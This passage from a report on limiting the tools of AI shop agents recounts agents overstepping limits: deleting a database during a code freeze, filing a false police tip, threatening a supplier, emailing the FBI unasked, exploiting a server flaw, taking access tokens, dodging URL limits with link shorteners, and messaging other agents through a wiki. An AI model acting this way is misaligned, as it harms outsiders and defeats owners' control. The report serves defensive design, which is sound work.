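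Forced check-ins, at which the agent pauses until a person has looked at its work, have to be frequent. There were 25 to 50 minutes of warning before Sonnet's email to the FBI. An hourly check-in would have had about a 40% to 85% chance of falling within that period, depending on how fast the model was writing. A check-in after every 100 messages would always have fallen within it.

Whoever checks on the agent has to look at the stock and the bank account rather than just ask it whether everything is all right, because late in its run Mythos 5 almost never admitted the possible harm that it had readily admitted earlier.

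Restarting an agent clears the history in which a false belief has taken hold. The best evidence that this helps also comes from Mythos 5, whose fresh copies recognised real systems far more often than the original did. But a restarted agent forgets which supplier was reliable and which customer is waiting for a refund. Giving it the old agent's notes solves this but risks passing on the false belief. Claudius's notes, for example, could have passed on its belief in a meeting that never took place. It would be better to give the new agent the bank statement, the order confirmations and a stock count.

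In Anthropic's replays of hacking agents, a prompt reminder of the task's limits and a working command for giving up each stopped the agent in most or all replays. Andon Labs could use its old test to find out whether similar measures would prevent breakdowns in a shop. It could run Sonnet 3.5 many times, restart it every simulated week in half of the runs, and count the escalations. If restarts cut the escalation rate from 20% to 5%, about 75 runs of each kind would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Those 150 runs are about half as many as it would take to show that a single model escalates less than 1% of the time.

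## Which tools to grant, and with what limits

An owner can also contain a confused agent by leaving out tools it doesn't need. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, applies the principle to language models. An agent may have functions it doesn't need, or broader permissions than a function requires, such as a database login that can delete records when the agent only has to read them. It may also be able to take serious actions without anyone's confirmation.

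OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer installs an add-on that can also send email, and an attacker then uses a malicious message to trick the assistant into forwarding them private information. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an add-on that only reads, by logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or by making the user press "send".

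The same measures work against a breakdown, because OWASP's definition of the weakness applies whatever makes the model malfunction. An owner can therefore limit an agent's tools without first settling whether it is confused, dishonest or careless. But a vending agent has to send email to do its job, so it needs finer limits than an email summariser does.

### Instructions and software limits

An instruction is part of the text a model reads, and it changes what the model is likely to write. With a software limit, a separate program checks each tool call after the model has written it and applies the same rule whatever the model's reasoning. An agent that concludes thieves are emptying its account may also conclude that an instruction no longer applies, but that reasoning won't let it spend more than the $50 on a prepaid card.

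Agents disobey instructions even when nothing dramatic is going on. Andon Labs found that its vending agents commonly gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. Haiku 4.5 submitted forms it had been told not to submit, and Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze.

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show the difference between stating a limit and enforcing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude's prompt included a statement that it had no internet access, but nobody had blocked its access. The statement may have made matters worse, since it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

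Instructions are still worth writing. In Anthropic's replays, a firm note from the operator kept Opus 4.7 away from the outside system every time. But that result comes from one model in one situation, and an owner would have to repeat the test for the next model.

Software limits have a different weakness. They do what the programmer wrote, even when the programmer meant something else. Several Claude models used link shorteners to get around Anthropic's limit on the length of web addresses. Mint reports that Meta runs its Muse agent in a virtual machine and uses a separate system, Sentinel, to control its internet access. Neither limit covered what Muse could promise a buyer, so neither helped the reviewer whose keyboard it sold. An owner should try to break a limit before relying on it, for example by telling the agent to email an unapproved address that the owner controls and checking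 whether the email arrives.

OWASP recommends that the system receiving the requests check every one. If the bank enforces the spending cap, for example, a fault in the shop's software can't raise it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example of the danger of checking permissions only once. A customer support agent gets broad access when it starts up. An attacker later takes over one of its add-ons and can reach customers' accounts because the agent still relies on the original permission check. Muse's "Allow Always" had much the same weakness, though no attacker was involved.

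### Gaps in a list of forbidden acts

The Pulse of NH quotes Anthropic's admission that its instructions to the Philadelphia agent "did not rule out form submissions". Software enforcing the bans on logins, new accounts, personal data and purchases would probably have let the false tip through too, since the agent left the name and contact fields blank. The ban on destructive submissions is hard to enforce in software because a program can't easily identify them.

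A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. Anthropic could have added form submissions to its list, but an agent working on randomly selected webpages would also have come across comment boxes and chat windows.

An allow list lets the agent do only what is on the list. The owner will still forget things, but will find out about them. If the owner leaves out a supplier, the software refuses the order, the shelf stays empty and somebody asks why. With a list of forbidden acts, anything the owner forgets to include succeeds and may go unnoticed, as the false tip did for 72 days.

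For a test on random webpages, a limit on the kind of action would have worked better than an allow list of sites, which nobody could have written in advance. Browsers normally open a page with a GET request and submit a form with a POST request. A program between the agent and the web could let the agent read every page but block POST requests. This would stop most form submissions, though some sites submit forms with GET, and it would also break some harmless search boxes.

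The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both kinds of list. They also warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give an agent access it should not have.

### Six tools

The table suggests limits for a small shop run by an agent.

| Tool | Known episodes | Can the owner undo the act? | Suitable limit | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing messages | FBI email, Haiku's threats | No | Approved recipients, approval for anyone else | Speed in finding new suppliers |
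| Web forms | False police tip, gym waiting list | Rarely | Reading only, approval before submission | Quick bookings and sign-ups |
| Payments and refunds | $50,000 of store credit, $5 MacBooks | Sometimes, with the other side's help | Spending cap and approved payees | Large orders and large refunds on the same day |
| Stored credentials | Break-in at Hugging Face | Can cancel them, but can't recover copied data | Short life, narrow access, storage outside the agent | Some long unattended jobs |
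| Deletion | Replit's database | Yes, with a backup | Recoverable deletion | Storage space, immediate erasure |
| Messages to other agents | Nuclear payment crisis, overnight chats | Can delete the message, but the other agent may have acted on it | Fixed formats and a limit on their number | Flexible teamwork |

**Outgoing messages.** A list of approved recipients would have stopped the emails to the FBI and MIT, but not Haiku's threats, because Haiku was writing to its own supplier. Messages to approved recipients also need a limit, such as a hold on any letter that mentions legal action. Newer models still need such limits. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission in Anthropic's tests.

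The delays hurt the shop most in its first weeks, when every supplier is new. Each supplier needs approval only once, so delays become rare as the approved list grows.

**Web forms.** The gym case shows why approving a site is not enough, since the user would certainly have approved the gym's. Only a check before each submission, or a booking system that didn't let one customer remove another, would have helped. In a notice on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says the agent also booked classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The Directorate treats this as a shortcut to what the user had asked for, which makes it less likely that the agent was confused.

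An agent can also misuse a site without filling in a form. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands there. This is a reason to keep an agent off sites it doesn't need to visit.

**Payments and refunds.** In his opinion piece *When AI agents go rogue*, Ashmore suggests that a person should approve any transfer of $10,000 or more. This threshold stops a single large mistake but does not limit the total, since an agent could make a hundred payments of $9,999. It is also far too high for a small shop, and would not have stopped Opus 4.8 from buying its $9,000 "membership".

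A cap has to cover everything the agent can give away. According to CBS News, people review Claudius's purchase requests, but an employee still got $200 out of it by claiming it had promised him a discount. Andon counts a direct loss of $49,000 from the agent that gave away store credit during its Happy Hour. A card limit would not have prevented that loss, because the agent didn't pay anyone.

Andon's staff paid refunds by hand, which is safe but slow, and the delay set off the nuclear payment crisis. Letting the agent pay small refunds itself, perhaps up to $20 a day, would cost little and might prevent such delays.

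**Stored credentials.** An agent can use a password without seeing it. Another program stores the password and adds it to each request that passes the checks, so the agent can't put it in an email or a public post. The Directorate and its partners also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and new ones for each high-impact action.

These measures don't cover credentials that the agent finds for itself. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens, a kind of temporary password, from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers. It used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs money.

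**Deletion** is the easiest tool to make safe. The agent's delete command can move a file to a bin that only a person can empty. If the bin keeps everything for 30 days, an owner who reads the log once a week will have time to restore whatever the agent should have kept. The shop pays for some extra storage, and a person has to erase personal data when a customer wants it gone at once.

Logs need stricter protection than other files. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to change any file, and it deletes logs that investigators would need. The agencies want a person to approve any deletion of logs, and they recommend that agents have no write access to them.

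**Messages to other agents.** Andon found the most grandiose language in these messages, which look harmless because no outsider reads them. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, one agent promised a proposal within two hours, and the chief executive agent announced an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". A fixed format, with fields for the product, quantity and price, leaves little room for such language, but the agents would lose the ability to discuss a problem that doesn't fit the fields.

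Giving the agents different tools creates a more serious risk. An agent without email could persuade a second agent to send a complaint for it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy, and the usual remedy is to check the requester's permissions.

Taking away the message tool may not stop agents from communicating. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that agents doing a web research task used a little-known German wiki as a message board. Researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. An agent that can post on the open web can reach other agents, so a limit on web forms also has to cover wikis and comment pages.

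### How the official guidance compares

OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place on its list of risks in 2025 to third in 2026. Malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads are still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Michael Bargury, whose security firm Zenity backs the project, comments in OWASP (2026) that this was the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incidents. He thinks the rankings and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. His firm has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the incidents described in this report.

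The government agencies are more cautious than OWASP. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

It would be better for an owner to judge each tool by the worst thing the agent could do with it, because judging risk by the task can mislead. Selling snacks is a low-risk business, but an agent that sells snacks and has unrestricted email access can accuse someone of a crime.

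Google's guide for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also recommends few tools with narrow functions and human approval for high-impact actions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google uses OWASP's term "excessive agency" and the agencies refer developers to OWASP's lists. Neither OWASP's 2025 guide nor the agencies' guidance reports an experiment on how much harm these measures prevent.

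The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands. A signed spending mandate applies this idea to payments:

1. The owner writes down the limits, for example $50 a day to three named wholesalers until the end of the year.
2. The owner signs them with a secret key that the agent doesn't have.
3. The agent attaches the signed mandate to each payment request.
4. The payment company checks the signature, the payee and the total spent so far, and refuses any request outside the limits.

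If the agent changes a single digit of the mandate, the signature no longer matches. The payment company therefore doesn't have to trust the agent or the shop's software, and the owner can later prove what they authorised. But a mandate doesn't show whether a purchase is a good one, and an owner who signs one that is too broad makes the same mistake as an owner who clicks "Allow Always".

### Two hundred shops over a year

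An owner can estimate how many breakdowns would reach an outsider by multiplying the number of agents, the number of weeks and the probability of each step. In an example with assumed figures, a company runs 200 shop agents for 50 weeks. Each agent has a 1% chance of breaking down in any week, 10% of breakdowns produce a message to an outsider, and review stops 90% of those messages. About one message would then reach an outsider over the 50 weeks.

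200 × 50 × 0.01 = 100 breakdowns

100 × 0.10 = 10 outside messages

10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 message that reaches a stranger

The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative values are also assumptions, except for 14%, which is roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers of Claude Code refused.

| Input | Starting value | Better case | Messages per year | Worse case | Messages per year |
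|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 400 | 2 |
| Weeks | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 52 | 1.04 |
| Weekly chance of a breakdown | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5% | 5 |
| Breakdowns that produce an outside message | 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 50% | 5 |
| Messages that review stops | 90% | 99% | 0.1 | 14% | 8.6 |

Review matters most within these ranges. If the share of messages that reviewers catch drops from 90% to 80%, twice as many get through, because reviewers miss 20% instead of 10%. Halving the breakdown rate with a better model would help exactly as much as raising the share caught from 90% to 95%. The company can also measure how well review works by slipping a few fake complaints into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, whereas nobody has a good estimate of the breakdown rate.

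A 90% review rate is optimistic if reviewers have to read everything. Suppose each agent sends 20 emails a week. That makes 200,000 a year, and ten of them, or one in 20,000, should be stopped. Reviewers who approve by habit would miss most of those ten. If 95% of the emails go to approved suppliers and skip review, reviewers have 10,000 to read, or about 200 a week. One in 1,000 should then be stopped, and at a minute per email, reviewing takes a little over three hours a week. A program would have to check the other 190,000 for threats like Haiku's.

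The example also treats the steps as independent, which can understate the risk in the worst weeks. Suppose the staff are away for two weeks, nobody reviews messages, and the lack of replies raises the weekly chance of a breakdown to 5%. Those two weeks produce 200 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2 messages that reach strangers, while the other 48 weeks produce 0.96, so two weeks account for about two-thirds of the year's total. The company can avoid this by having the software hold unreviewed messages until someone returns, but it would then go two weeks without new suppliers.

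Even with an average of one message a year, the number will vary from year to year. If the messages occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 37%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. A company whose true average was three would have a 5% chance of a year with none. If all the agents run on the same model and go wrong for the same reason, as Anthropic warned they might in its Project Vend report, the company could have several quiet years and then ten messages in a day.

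### A limit on lost money

For payments, the owner can do better than an estimate and calculate the most an agent can lose before anyone notices:

maximum loss = daily cap × detection lag in days

With a cap of $50 a day and a lag of 72 days, as in Philadelphia, each agent could lose the company at most $3,600. If all 200 agents went wrong at once, the company could lose $720,000. Checking the accounts every day would reduce the maximum loss to $50 per agent, or $10,000 in total.

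Halving the cap and halving the lag reduce the maximum loss equally, but a lower cap makes the agent less useful. A cap of $50 a day is too low for the $272.50 order that Haiku argued about, while a cap of $350 a week would allow it. Since 72 days can include parts of 12 calendar weeks, the agent could lose up to $4,200 under the weekly cap, which seems a reasonable price for being able to buy stock in bulk.

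The calculation holds only if the cap covers every way an agent can lose money, including refunds, discounts and store credit. It fails if the agent can open a second account or create more agents with their own caps. The maximum loss also depends on agents being unable to change their own privileges, as the Directorate and its partners recommend.

### Police reports and leaked passwords

No similar calculation works for a false police report. A limit of one report a day would be useless, because the first one can do all the damage. The amount of damage depends on what other people decide. A clerk may delete the report in a minute, or detectives may spend weeks on it and question an innocent person. Even if the owner notices after an hour, the police may already have acted.

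The law doesn't set a clear penalty either. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that in Pennsylvania it is generally a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to the police. That description seems to fit neither a program nor a company that learned of the tip ten weeks later.

The agent's spending cap and approval steps don't limit the harm from a leaked password, because whoever has it can use it outside the agent's software. One password may also give access to a system that contains others. The owner can cancel the password after discovering the leak, but can't get back what someone has already copied. Making the password expire after an hour gives only limited protection, since a program can copy a customer list in seconds.

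The exception is a credential that the receiving service restricts. A thief who gets the number of a prepaid card with $50 on it can take at most $50. An owner who has to give an agent a credential should therefore look for a restricted one, such as a login that can only read a wholesaler's price list.

### The order in which to grant tools

The loss calculation suggests letting an agent spend money before letting it write emails, though many owners would probably do the reverse. A shop agent could start with reading, note-taking and recoverable deletion, and then get a capped card for approved wholesalers. Free-form email to strangers and unrestricted web forms would come much later, each with an approval step. A small shop may never have a good reason to give its agent the password to an account that has no built-in limit.

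An agent can't buy much if it can't write to suppliers, but an order form solves most of this problem. If the agent can fill in only the product, quantity and delivery date, it can restock the machine but can't send legal threats. It also can't haggle, so the shop would lose money when suppliers quote absurd prices, as they sometimes do in Vending-Bench 2. To avoid this, the owner could negotiate the prices once and leave the repeat orders to the agent.

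The government agencies recommend giving an agent more access in stages and taking some back after a failure. This works well for tools with a maximum loss. After a good year, an owner might raise the daily cap from $50 to $100, knowing that this raises the most the agent could lose in 72 days from $3,600 to $7,200. A good year is a much weaker reason to stop requiring approval for emails to strangers. At the rates assumed above, a single agent would send a false accusation to an outsider about once in 20 years even without review, so one year without such a message is little evidence that approval is unnecessary.
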